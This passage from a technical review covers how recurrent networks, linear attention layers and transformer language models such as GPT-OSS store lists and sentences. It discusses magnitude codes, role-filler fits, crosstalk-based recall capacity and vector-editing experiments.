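The vectors e_new and e_old represent the new and old symbols and are the same at every position. The vector s_j sets the size at position j. Each of its components follows a learned curve, gγ^j + βj + b, with separate values of g, γ, β and b for each neuron. The table gives the share of edits that produced the intended output, averaged over five training runs.

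| Neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same vector at a different size | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With γ and β fixed at 1, which removes the learned dependence on position, the size edit worked only 21 percent of the time for 64 neurons.

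Linear subspaces for each position became reliable only gradually as network size increased, although Csordás and colleagues summarise the networks with 128 or more neurons as having them. At 128 neurons, even the subspaces for pairs of positions worked only about half the time. At 256, the subspaces for pairs worked well, but separate subspaces for single positions became reliable only at 512.

The size edit worked at every scale, so its success alone doesn't show that a network uses only magnitude. Because s_j has a separate value for each neuron, the edit binds a symbol to a position elementwise, as in multiply-add-permute. It can therefore reproduce a code in which some neurons store early positions and others store later ones. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks thus also depends on their gates and on the failure of the subspace edits.

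### Writing and reading a magnitude code

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model that stores lists in this way by design. It adds the first symbol's vector at full size, the second at 0.4 times full size, the third at 0.16, and so on. Take four letters in two dimensions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, 0) and D = (0, −1). The list A, C, B becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 × (−1, 0) + 0.16 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.16).

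To read the list, the model finds the letter with the highest dot product, outputs it, subtracts it at the right size, and repeats:

| State | Score for A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.16) | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.6 | −0.16 | A |
| after subtracting A: (−0.4, 0.16) | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.4 | −0.16 | C |
| after subtracting 0.4 × C: (0, 0.16) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 | B |

The factor has to be below one half so that all the letters after the first add up to less than the first. With a factor of 0.4, for example, they add up to 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … ≈ 0.67, compared with 1 for the first letter. The same holds at every later step, so the network always outputs the largest remaining letter. In the toy model, the subtraction happens when the output comes back as input, because the end-of-list marker resets the size to −1. All five training runs of the model reached perfect accuracy.

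A linear probe for the second letter fails on this code. Consider the two-letter lists made from A and C, which all lie on one line:

| List | C, C | C, A | A, C | A, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component of the state | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Second letter | C | A | C | A |

The second letter alternates along the line, so no single threshold separates A from C. The state does encode the second letter, but the threshold for reading it depends on the first. If the first letter is A, the second is A when the component is above 1 and C when it is below. A subspace swap fails for a similar reason, because the direction that encodes the second letter also encodes the first.

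Explaining away also works by subtraction, but in a random network crosstalk can make its first guesses wrong. Here the first guess is reliable because the first item is larger than everything else combined.

Numerical precision limits how long a sequence the code can store. If the first letter has size 1 and each later letter is 0.4 times the size of the one before, the ninth has a size of about 0.0007. In the 16-bit format bf16, numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so one component could not hold both the first letter and the ninth. The trained GRUs still learned such codes in bf16. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many neurons together provide the missing precision, and they leave the code's capacity an open question. The code is also suited only to reading items in order, forwards or backwards, because reading the fifth item requires removing the four larger ones first.

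### The part played by feedback

An obvious explanation for the magnitude code is that the network has too few neurons to give each pair of symbol and position an independent direction. With 30 symbols and nine positions, there are 270 possible pairs, but 64 neurons allow at most 64 independent directions. A magnitude code needs only 30 directions, each at several sizes.

But space is only part of the explanation. Csordás and colleagues also trained GRUs that received a blank input instead of feedback at each output step. With 64 neurons, these networks solved the task perfectly and used a different code.

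| Networks with 64 neurons | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Lists repeated correctly | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Edit: one subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Edit: one subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Edit: same vector at a different size | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Nonlinear probe (multilayer perceptron) | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU decoder, no feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
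| New GRU decoder, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A network with 64 neurons is large enough to learn a code that a linear probe can mostly read. Networks of that size learn a magnitude code when feedback lets them remove each symbol after producing it. Networks with 48 neurons and no feedback did not learn the task well.

Feedback may also explain much of the difference from the networks with slots, which received no input while producing outputs and had to repeat the sequence many times. Peeling off a symbol destroys the stored copy, so this method would not suit that task unless the network wrote the symbol back.

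The table also shows that a more flexible probe doesn't necessarily help much, since the multilayer perceptron did almost as badly as the linear probe. Csordás and colleagues had more success with a decoder that reads one symbol at a time and uses each answer to find the next. They built it specifically for magnitude codes, but it scored 0.97 on the networks with feedback and 0.96 on those without, so a high score on this probe is only weak evidence of which code a network uses.

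*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear maps from a network's state to the variables it might encode. The nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear maps stayed closer to the network's performance. Even the linear maps sometimes outperformed the network, which suggests that a map can partly learn the task itself. The magnitude probe might do this too, because it contains a small trained network. The size edit is less open to this objection because it only adds a vector determined by the position and the two symbols.

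### Does a role-filler fit answer the finding?

Zhang and McCoy reply that TPRs can capture codes like the one Csordás and colleagues found. Their evidence comes from simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs (another gated design), all with 256 neurons. The networks perfectly copied or reversed lists of exactly six symbols from an alphabet of 20. Zhang and McCoy then fitted the role-filler formula with left-to-right roles. Its substitution accuracy averaged 99.97 percent, and the lowest for any combination of network and task was 99.90 percent.

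They also trained a linear probe for each position. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on the simple recurrent networks but less accurate on the gated ones. The table gives their accuracy in percent; chance is 5%.

| Position in the input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copy | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 |
| GRU, reverse | 58.7 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |
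| LSTM, copy | 100 | 97.8 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| LSTM, reverse | 65.9 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 87.1 | 98.9 | 100 |

In both reversing networks, accuracy is lowest for the first symbol, which the network outputs last. In the copying networks, later symbols are mostly harder to read. A code that gives smaller magnitudes to symbols needed later would produce this pattern, so these networks may use magnitude to some extent. Alternatively, they might just reserve fewer dimensions for those symbols.

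The reply is mathematically right. The toy model's state is a TPR whose roles are the single numbers 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. Writing to such a code is linear, since changing one symbol adds the same vector whatever the other symbols are. Reading from it is not, because roles that differ only in length are never linearly independent. Substitution accuracy measures only whether the writing is linear, because the original decoder still does the reading. A network can therefore score highly on substitution even when linear probes fail to recover its symbols.

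The two results are therefore compatible. Csordás and colleagues argued against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature has its own direction. A role-filler fit does not refute their argument, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still lists their GRUs as a counterexample to the strong version. The results are still consistent with a weaker idea, that the state is a sum of parts, each of which depends on one symbol and its position. The size edits also support this idea, since they worked between 83 and 95 percent of the time at every scale.

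However, the reply's experiment doesn't apply to the networks in question. It has 256 neurons for 120 pairs of position and symbol (six positions times 20 symbols), or about one pair for every two neurons. The smallest GRUs of Csordás and colleagues had to handle more than four pairs per neuron. And their networks with 256 neurons did not rely on magnitude alone, since edits to pairs of symbols worked 97 percent of the time and a linear probe scored 0.89.

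The earlier fit to a reversing GRU with 60 neurons is also inconclusive. It needed role vectors with six components, whereas a pure magnitude code needs only one. But ten digits in six positions make only 60 pairs, so 60 neurons were enough for each pair to have a separate direction.

A direct test would be to fit the formula to GRUs with 48 or 64 neurons, trained with feedback on the original task of nine positions and 30 symbols. If role vectors with a single component gave high substitution accuracy, the network would be encoding position only in the size of each symbol's contribution. If the fit needed more components, the angles between the role vectors would show how much the network also uses direction. The experimenter could then rescale one symbol's contribution from the size for second place to the size for fifth, and check whether the network outputs that symbol fifth.

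## How many associations linear attention can recall

The trained networks described so far stored lists in a single vector. Some recent language models use linear attention, which stores information about earlier tokens in a matrix instead. By design, its update rule builds a tensor product representation, so researchers don't need to fit a role-filler formula to find out whether the matrix holds bound pairs. The open questions are how many pairs the matrix can hold and how much of that capacity a trained model uses.

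### Keys as roles, values as fillers

At each token, a linear attention layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q from its input. It adds the outer product of value and key to its state, then multiplies the state by the query to get its output:

state(t) = state(t − 1) + v(t) ⊗ k(t)

output(t) = state(t) q(t)

Suppose the layer has stored Paris under the key for France and Tokyo under the key for Japan. Querying it with the key for France gives

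(Paris ⊗ France + Tokyo ⊗ Japan) France = Paris (France · France) + Tokyo (Japan · France).

If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular, the output is exactly Paris. If their dot product is 0.3, the output is Paris plus 0.3 times Tokyo.

Linear attention performs binding, superposition and unbinding, with keys as roles and values as fillers. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that Smolensky's results on crosstalk therefore carry over. The main difference is that the designer of a classic tensor product representation (TPR) knows the structure in advance, whereas a linear attention layer learns all its vectors.

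Schlag and colleagues also showed how the rule follows from ordinary attention, which scores the query against every earlier key, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. Without the softmax, the layer can add up the outer products first and apply the query afterwards. It then needs to store only a matrix of fixed size, while ordinary attention must keep every earlier key and value.

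The standard test of such a state is associative recall. The input lists pairs of tokens, such as A 6 B 3 C 7, and later repeats some of the first members. After a second A, the model has to produce 6. The layer computes k and v at a single position, but the members of a pair sit at neighbouring positions. Most current designs therefore add a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with the vectors of the few tokens before it. At the token 6, the layer can then form k from A and v from 6.

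Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, found this mechanism in a trained model. They simplified Mamba, a recurrent design, to a single layer of linear attention with a convolution. Its state looked like random numbers until they multiplied it on both sides by matrices computed from the model's weights, which translated keys and values back into tokens. The result closely resembled a table with an entry for each key-value pair in the input. The method depends on having a single linear layer whose weights are known.

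### Crosstalk in a matrix state

The noise calculation for a random recurrent network needs only small changes. Let the keys be random unit vectors of length d_k and the values random unit vectors of length d_v, so that the state has S = d_k d_v entries. After M pairs, querying with the key k_m gives

v_m + Σ (k_j · k_m) v_j,

where the sum runs over the other M − 1 pairs. The model then picks an answer by clean-up, in which the right value scores

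1 + Σ (k_j · k_m)(v_j · v_m).

The dot product of two random d-dimensional unit vectors has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Each term of the sum is a product of two such dot products, so its variance is 1/(d_k d_v), or 1/S. The other pairs therefore add a total variance of (M − 1)/S.

A wrong value picks up the same crosstalk, and it may also happen to resemble the right value. This adds variance 1/d_v, which equals d_k/S, as if the state held d_k more pairs. The sensitivity of the readout is therefore about

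s = √(S/(M + d_k)).

Apart from the added d_k, this is the formula for a vector state with S in place of the number of neurons.

The right value has to score higher than all D − 1 other values, and the largest of D random scores is roughly √(2 ln D) standard deviations above the average. Koren and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of correct recall as G(s − √(2 ln D)), where G is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. The accuracy of their trained linear models closely followed this curve across many combinations of d_k and d_v. When the input contains many queries, the queries and padding also enter the state, which made the effective M about a quarter larger.

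Koren and colleagues reported the best of several training runs for each setting because they wanted to know whether a solution existed. The complete Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinearities, followed a curve of the same shape, but they had to roughly halve the assumed noise from stored pairs to fit the data.

### Reproducing a value or choosing one

The capacity of the same matrix depends heavily on what the model does with the readout. Qiao (2025) proved in *Attention as Conditioning* that for random unit vectors, the expected squared error of the readout is exactly (M − 1)/d_k. Giving the values more dimensions doesn't reduce this error, because the crosstalk consists of whole value vectors, each scaled by the overlap between two keys. If the query is the key itself, a perfect readout requires the keys to be perpendicular to one another, and at most d_k keys can be.

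Choosing the right value from a known list is easier than reading it out accurately, because most of the crosstalk points in directions that don't favour any candidate. Qiao proved that the number of recallable items can then grow almost as fast as d_k², if keys and values have the same length. In simulations with d_k from 16 to 256, the number of items grew as d_k^1.22 when the readout had to be accurate and as d_k^1.89 when it only had to identify the value.

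Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for a task in which every key must retrieve its own value from among the M stored values. For random Gaussian vectors of length d, some matrix succeeds if d² is above 2M ln M, and no matrix does if it is below. They also proved that the plain sum of outer products succeeds if d² is above 8M ln M. The larger constant makes sense because even the lowest of the M correct scores has to exceed the highest wrong score for the same key. These thresholds hold as d goes to infinity, so the last three figures below are rough.

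| Requirement | Associations in a 128 × 128 matrix |
|---|---|
| Expected squared error of at most 25 percent | 33 |
| Right value always first, plain sum of outer products | about 350 |
| Right value always first, best possible matrix | about 1,160 |
| Right value in the top tenth for nearly every key | about 4,000 |

The last row could matter in a deep network, where later layers may be able to pick the right value from a shortlist. A recurrent layer probably can't build the best possible matrix, because that requires having all the associations at once.

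All these results assume random vectors. *TANSAR* (2026), a study of editable matrix memories, tested keys that share a common direction and fall into 64 topics. It reports that, with keys of length 1,024, these correlations multiplied the crosstalk variance by more than four. The number of associations the memory could hold at a fixed readout error fell from 257 to 58. Subtracting the average key raised it to 101. But the memory still ranked the right value first at least 98 percent of the time with up to 4,096 associations.

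### What trained layers recall

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured how many associations trained layers can recall. The main task used 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, and drew new pairs for every input so that the model could not memorise them. The standard model had four heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), each with a 16-by-16 state, so S = 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024.

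The number of pairs recalled levelled off at about 32, or S/32 for a state of S entries, however many pairs were presented. The same ratio held approximately for states of 256 and 4,096 entries. At a fixed state size, changing the division into heads or varying the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million made little difference. Qiao also found that total state size mattered far more than the number of heads. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the number recalled fell to S/36.

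The crosstalk formula gives nearly the same ratios, although Lindqvist and Orvieto do not make this comparison. If we ignore chance similarity between values, recall is correct half the time when S/M = 2 ln D, so M/2 = S/(4 ln D) associations are recalled. This is S/33 for D = 4,096 possible values and S/39 for D = 16,384. The next table includes chance similarity and uses the full accuracy integral, with S = 1,024 and D = 4,096.

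| Pairs presented | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share recalled | over 99% | 88% | 67% | 49% | 28% |
| Predicted number recalled | 16 | 28 | 32 | 31 | 27 |

The formula therefore predicts both the plateau near 32 and the gradual decline in accuracy that Lindqvist and Orvieto observed. It also shows that a layer storing S/32 pairs loses about one in eight, so S/32 is more than the layer can store reliably.

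Lindqvist and Orvieto then used S/36 to predict how many associations one layer of a language model could recall. Each layer of their 340-million-parameter models has S = 131,072, so the predicted number is about 3,600. They trained single layers of this size on inputs of about 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. Plain linear attention recalled 3,018 of the pairs, and DeltaNet, a variant described below, recalled 3,442.

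The random-code formula predicts about 3,850 here, so the large layers did worse than random codes would. Adding a quarter to the noise, as Koren and colleagues found for their version of the task, lowers the prediction to about 3,440. But the same correction would lower the prediction for 64 pairs in the small model from 31 to about 23, which is too few. The formula can therefore estimate a layer's capacity to within perhaps 30 percent, but it can't show that the layer's learned codes are random.

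### Forgetting and correcting

Plain linear attention never removes anything from its state. One remedy is a forgetting gate, which shrinks the old state at every step, as the factor L does in the random network. Unlike L, the gate's factor can depend on the current token, so the layer can in principle keep its state while that state is useful and clear it afterwards.

The delta rule removes only what is stored under the current key. Schlag and colleagues describe it as reading the old value, removing it and writing a new one. The update is

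state(t) = state(t − 1) + β (v − state(t − 1) k) ⊗ k,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value to replace. DeltaNet is linear attention with this rule. If a text first pairs a key with 6 and later with 3, plain linear attention returns the sum of the two values, whereas DeltaNet with β = 1 returns 3.

The delta rule also changes how overlapping keys interfere. Suppose the keys for France and Japan again have a dot product of 0.3, and the layer stores Paris first and then Tokyo, with β = 1. Querying with Japan gives exactly Tokyo, because the layer subtracted the overlap before writing. But querying with France gives 0.91 × Paris + 0.3 × Tokyo, so the older item is slightly weaker. Lindqvist and Orvieto saw this advantage for recent items when they trained layers to copy random tokens. Variants with the delta rule copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first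 16, while plain linear attention did somewhat better on the first 16.

The subtraction can also keep an item out of the state altogether. Qiao noted that the delta rule is the same equation as the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of animal learning, which explains blocking. If an animal already expects food after a light, and then sees the light and hears a tone together before food, it learns little about the tone. In a delta-rule layer, a key contributes little if another key present with it already retrieves the value. The effect was weak in small trained models, about 0.08 on a scale where 1 is complete blocking, but models without the error correction scored about 0.002.

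Gates can make much of a state useless for recall by erasing its contents too quickly. When copying 4,096 random tokens, plain linear attention got 91 percent right and DeltaNet got 90 percent. Kimi Delta Attention, which has the same state size but a separate gate for each component of the key, got only 48.5 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that 44 percent of those components lost half their contents in less than one token. Two gated designs with a single gate per head learned gate values that erased almost nothing on this task, and they scored 84 and 88 percent.

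### Failures caused by the design or the training

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one ingredient at a time in small models with 1,024 state entries and about 29,000 parameters. The models had to recall 32 pairs, with 26 possible values. By the S/(4 ln D) estimate, a state of this size should be enough to recall nearly 80 pairs.

Without a convolution, a DeltaNet with a forgetting gate averaged 52 percent. Adding one raised this to 98 percent without enlarging the state. A version of Mamba-2 improved from 15 to 59 percent. Part of the DeltaNet gap came from the learning rate. After Boesch and Wee tuned it, the gated DeltaNet reached 87 percent without a convolution and 99.9 percent with one, but tuning barely helped the Mamba-2 model without a convolution. Comparisons between recurrent designs can therefore be misleading if only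 some include a convolution.

A harder task had only four pairs, followed by a stretch of irrelevant tokens and a single query at the end. All three kinds of recurrent model that Boesch and Wee tested stayed at chance, about 2 percent, for inputs of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. A model with ordinary attention scored 100 percent. Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to the recurrent models never learning to ignore the irrelevant tokens, because one answer per input gave them too little to learn from. Four pairs could not have filled the state, which holds 32, and gradual forgetting should have done less damage at the shorter lengths.

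They then trained the same model with a curriculum in which the distance between the pairs and the query varied at random from zero to the full length, so that some examples were easy. Accuracy at the full distance rose from 0.021 to 1.000, though not in every run. With the curriculum, 7 of 10 training runs scored above 80 percent, compared with 1 of 10 for runs that instead had several queries per input.

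Longer inputs needed a more careful schedule. At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance increased on a fixed timetable, but all six succeeded when it increased only while the model was answering well enough. The models were tiny and the task artificial, but even one success shows that the state was large enough for the task.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found a similar gap in language models. They gave each model a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by a copy of it, and had it predict each token of the copy from everything before it. A model with ordinary attention got 95 percent right, and a DeltaNet model got 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens the DeltaNet model scored about 50 percent, the same as when it hadn't seen the passage first. After further training on copying, it scored 99.8 percent without enlarging its state.

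That training cut the model's accuracy at ordinary next-token prediction from 49 to 22 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto got better results from a milder change. For the last fifth of normal training, they repeated some sentences later in the text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Across four linear designs, this raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points, with a small loss in general language modelling. They suggest that ordinary text gives too little practice at recall, since only about 1.7 percent of its tokens completed a rare two-token sequence that had appeared earlier in the same context.

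### Larger states and looped transformers

Training explains much of the gap, but a larger state also helps. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) binds each value to two keys instead of one, which makes the state a three-dimensional array. A second key of length E makes the state E times larger but adds few parameters. In a minimal model, a state 16 times as large stored roughly 16 times as many pairs, consistent with the crosstalk formula.

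They also tested this on language models with about 400 million parameters. Using a second key to make the state of a gated DeltaNet four times larger raised its average score on six recall tasks from 26.2 to 31.1 percent. Other ways of enlarging the state by the same factor reached at most 28.5 percent, and a Transformer scored 41.6 percent. All the models were trained on the same data, so state size did affect their recall. The models could still have had unused capacity, because crosstalk declines smoothly as the state grows. A model that stores many irrelevant pairs can therefore benefit from a larger state even if better training would have made a smaller one sufficient.

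The same question arises for looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly, feeding its output back in as input. The activations passed between rounds are a recurrent state. This state usually has one vector per input token, so it grows with the input. Zhang (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, analysed a compressed version that passes on only a fixed number of vectors, or slots, but can reread the input at every round.

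Zhang proved that a computer can simulate the compressed version with little more memory than the slots take up. More rounds add computation but no storage, apart from a counter. A model that writes out its reasoning as text can store more as it goes, because each new token stays available. Under a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory, a loop with a very small state therefore cannot solve some problems that are solvable in a reasonable number of steps, but a model that writes enough text can.

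In one experiment, the model had to follow several chains of pointers at once and report where each ended. When it had fewer slots than chains, average accuracy was 4 percent, and results hardly varied between training runs. With enough slots, it succeeded in every run under some settings but only in some runs under others. Zhang attributes the failures that occurred with enough slots to training.

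### Telling a full state from an unused one

"Full" here means that the readout can no longer separate the stored pairs, not that the state has reached its limit in bits. Recording 4,096 choices among 16,384 values takes about 57,000 bits, while a state of 131,072 numbers at 16 bits each has about 2.1 million bits. A different code or a better decoder might therefore recover more from a state of the same size.

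The best evidence of whether a state is full comes from varying the load and the state size separately, since one wrong answer does not show this. If crosstalk causes the errors, accuracy should decline gradually as pairs are added, starting at roughly the load the formula predicts, and doubling the state size should about double that load. Lindqvist and Orvieto's small models showed both effects. Boesch and Wee's models did not, since they were already at chance with four pairs, a small fraction of the load the state could hold.

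Retraining can also show whether a failure was due to a lack of capacity. If the same architecture later succeeds with the same state size and load, capacity was not the problem. Another failure is weaker evidence that capacity was lacking, because the training may still have been inadequate, as with the fixed timetable at 512 tokens. The wording of the query also affects recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced answers in documents with random words, so that a model could find the new answer only by looking it up. A Kimi Delta Attention model gave the new answer to 14 percent of trivia questions, but to 60 percent when the prompt repeated the four words that preceded the answer in the document. The state therefore held the information needed for many of the questions that the model got wrong without those words.

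## Symbolic tasks in GPT-OSS and sentence encodings in seven language models

A GRU that reverses lists passes a single vector to its decoder, so researchers know where to look for the list. A transformer language model instead computes a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at every layer, and each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. Researchers therefore have to choose which vectors to fit with a role-filler formula. In seven models, McCoy and colleagues (2026) fitted only the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence. In GPT-OSS-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, they fitted the vectors the model computed over a whole problem in arithmetic, logic, code or grammar.

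### Whole sentences in the vector for a full stop

In these models, a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can reflect the whole sentence. Earlier studies had also found information about a sentence's truth and sentiment in the vectors for its punctuation marks.

The models were Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Llama-3.1-8b, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12b and Qwen3-14b, whose vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 components. McCoy and colleagues took the full stop's vector from five layers of each model, for three kinds of input:

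- lists of three to five different nouns, such as "lion, trouble, kindness"
- simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet"
- complex sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer"

A language model has no decoder that reconstructs a sentence from the vector at its full stop, so McCoy and colleagues trained their own. Each decoder was a small transformer that received only this vector and had to write out the sentence or list. The decoders were perfect on simple sentences, even with vectors from the first layer. They usually reproduced more than 85 percent of lists and more than half of complex sentences exactly. A single wrong or misplaced word counted as a failure, so the vectors must encode word order as well as content.

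The researchers then fitted the role-filler formula to the full stops' vectors and gave the fitted vectors to the same decoders. For lists, roles that count position from both ends did about as well as the real vectors. Roles that identify each noun by the word before it did much worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 positional roles. For simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect results.

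More surprisingly, for complex sentences, roles that count position from both ends did much better than roles based on grammar, such as "adjective describing the object". The decoder had to write the words in order, which might have favoured the position-based roles, so McCoy and colleagues trained further decoders to write out a parse, a bracketed description of the sentence's grammar. The position-based roles still worked best, so the full stop seems to store a sentence mainly as a sequence of words.

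A likely reason the decoders failed on many complex sentences is that language models learn to predict the next token, which seldom requires the vector at the full stop to preserve every adjective in the sentence before it. Lack of room doesn't explain the failures. If GPT-OSS stored 12 words in its 2,880 components with random codes, a simple readout would have a sensitivity of √(2,880/12), or about 15, and a sensitivity of about 6 is enough to read a word from this vocabulary of roughly 120 words with 1 percent error.

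This experiment shows what information the models encode at full stops, but not whether they use it, because the researchers trained separate decoders to extract it. In the GPT-OSS tasks, the model produced the answers itself.

### Replacing every input vector in GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS worked on six tasks. The examples here are simplified.

| Task | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 |
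| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. |
| Code execution | a function that puts Q at the front of a list, called on S, M, V | Q, S, M, V |
| Passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Present tense | The economists stopped the polite tourists. | The economists stop the polite tourists. |
| Question | The professor would visit the musician. | Would the professor visit the musician? |

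The model got 76 percent of the syllogisms right, 94 percent of the passives, and more than 96 percent in each of the other tasks. The prompt led straight to the final answer, so the model could not write out its reasoning first.

The substitution worked as follows:

1. Record GPT-OSS's vector for each token of the problem at each of 25 layers (the initial embeddings and 24 layers of processing).
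2. Fit one formula per layer. All tokens in a layer share the same filler vectors, role vectors and matrix W.
3. For a new problem, calculate every token's vector from the formulas and put these in place of the model's own vectors at every layer. The instructions and worked examples keep their real vectors, which are the same for every problem.
4. Let GPT-OSS write its answer, drawing on the fitted vectors, and check whether it is correct.

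The vectors must be replaced at every layer, because otherwise the model could recover the problem from the real vectors that remained. Before fitting, McCoy and colleagues also rescaled all components of the vectors to the same spread, so that a few components with very large values wouldn't dominate the squared error. They reversed the rescaling before putting the vectors into the model.

They compared five role schemes to find out whether a token's vector holds only that token or the earlier ones too, and whether the roles depend on the task. For the word "helped" in "The spy helped the poet", the schemes are:

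| Role scheme | Assumed contents of the vector for "helped" |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | The, spy and helped, all in the same role |
| Position, own token only | helped, with two words before it |
| Position, all tokens so far | The, spy and helped, each with its position from both ends |
| Task-specific, own token only | helped as verb |
| Task-specific, all tokens so far | The as the subject's article, spy as subject noun and helped as verb, each as seen from the verb |

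The last scheme did best on all six tasks. The largest loss of accuracy compared with the unmodified model was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

Task-specific roles probably performed best because a token's position in the text often doesn't determine its function. For example, the second number is multiplied by the third in 7 + −6 × 3 but by the first in 7 × −6 + 3. The arithmetic roles record each number's place, whether it is negative, and which operators have appeared so far. In the code task, a letter's role includes the name of the list it belongs to.

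The "as seen from" part of the role also helps, because it gives a word a separate role for each token whose vector contains it. In "The tall poet helped the spy", the word "tall" should affect the vector for "poet", which it describes, differently from the vector for "spy", and separate roles allow for this.

The winning scheme had more roles than its closest rival in five of the six tasks, which could have given it an unfair advantage. But for syllogisms it had fewer (1,772 versus 1,956) and still did better. In the three grammar tasks, it did only slightly better than roles based on position, so the fit alone is weak evidence that GPT-OSS uses grammatical roles in those tasks.

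The formula can describe how GPT-OSS stores a problem, but not how it solves it. In arithmetic, the formula adds up a separate contribution from each number. No such sum can equal a × b + c, because the effect of changing b depends on a. A linear readout therefore cannot extract the answer from the fitted vectors, and GPT-OSS must do much of the calculation while it writes its answer. Its real vectors may contain partial results, but its answers evidently depend little on them.

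### Changing a word and moving a word

McCoy and colleagues next edited the model's real vectors by subtracting one role-filler pair and adding another. They tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903.

In one kind of edit, the experimenter gives GPT-OSS the problem −2 + 3 × −4, whose answer is −14, and edits the model's vectors to change the 3 to an 8. According to the formula, the 3 contributes to its own vector and to the vector for every later token. The experimenter subtracts the contribution of 3 as the second number from each of these vectors, at every layer, and adds that of 8. The edit works if GPT-OSS answers −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8 percent of the time.

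Role edits keep a sentence's words but change its structure. For example, an experimenter might want the model to continue "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as though the economists were the polite ones. The experimenter edits the vector for "tourists" by subtracting "polite" as object adjective and adding it as subject adjective. The vector for "economists" contains no trace of "polite", because that word comes later in the original sentence. In the new sentence, "polite" comes before "economists", so the formula requires adding it to that vector too.

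| Role edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in an expression | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause | 0.958 |

McCoy and colleagues also changed only the vectors of the edited token. Filler edits still worked almost as well, but role edits became much less accurate. The researchers conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vectors and spreads information about structure across many tokens.

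The example suggests why. If only the vectors for "polite" change, the vectors for "tourists" and the full stop still describe polite tourists, and the vectors for "economists" still describe ordinary economists. GPT-OSS's attention also depends on word position, and the edit leaves "polite" in its old place. So most of the information available to the model still matches the old sentence. By contrast, changing the vectors from which the model copies a word may be enough to replace that word with another.

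A successful role edit might simply change a word's position in the text and not its grammatical role. To check this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

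Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but between different grammatical roles. If only position mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. When the edit matched the sentence, accuracy was between 0.94 and 1.00. A mismatched edit worked at most 7 percent of the time with prepositional phrases, as in these examples, but up to 61 percent of the time with relative clauses. GPT-OSS therefore responds to grammatical roles, but in some constructions it may not separate them cleanly from word order.

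Cao and Wang (2026) show why such checks matter in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*. They collected 41 cases in which they knew whether a model used a particular representation, and in 34 of them it did not. Counting every decodable representation as used gave 13 false positives, and accepting intervention results without further checks gave 7. Their full protocol, which includes edits to the wrong role as a control, gave 1. When they applied it to T5 models trained to turn sentences into logical formulas, the results supported the claim that the models use role-filler information.

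### Pairs left out of the fit

To check whether the language models build pairs such as spy-as-subject from reusable parts, McCoy and colleagues repeated their withheld-pair test on them.

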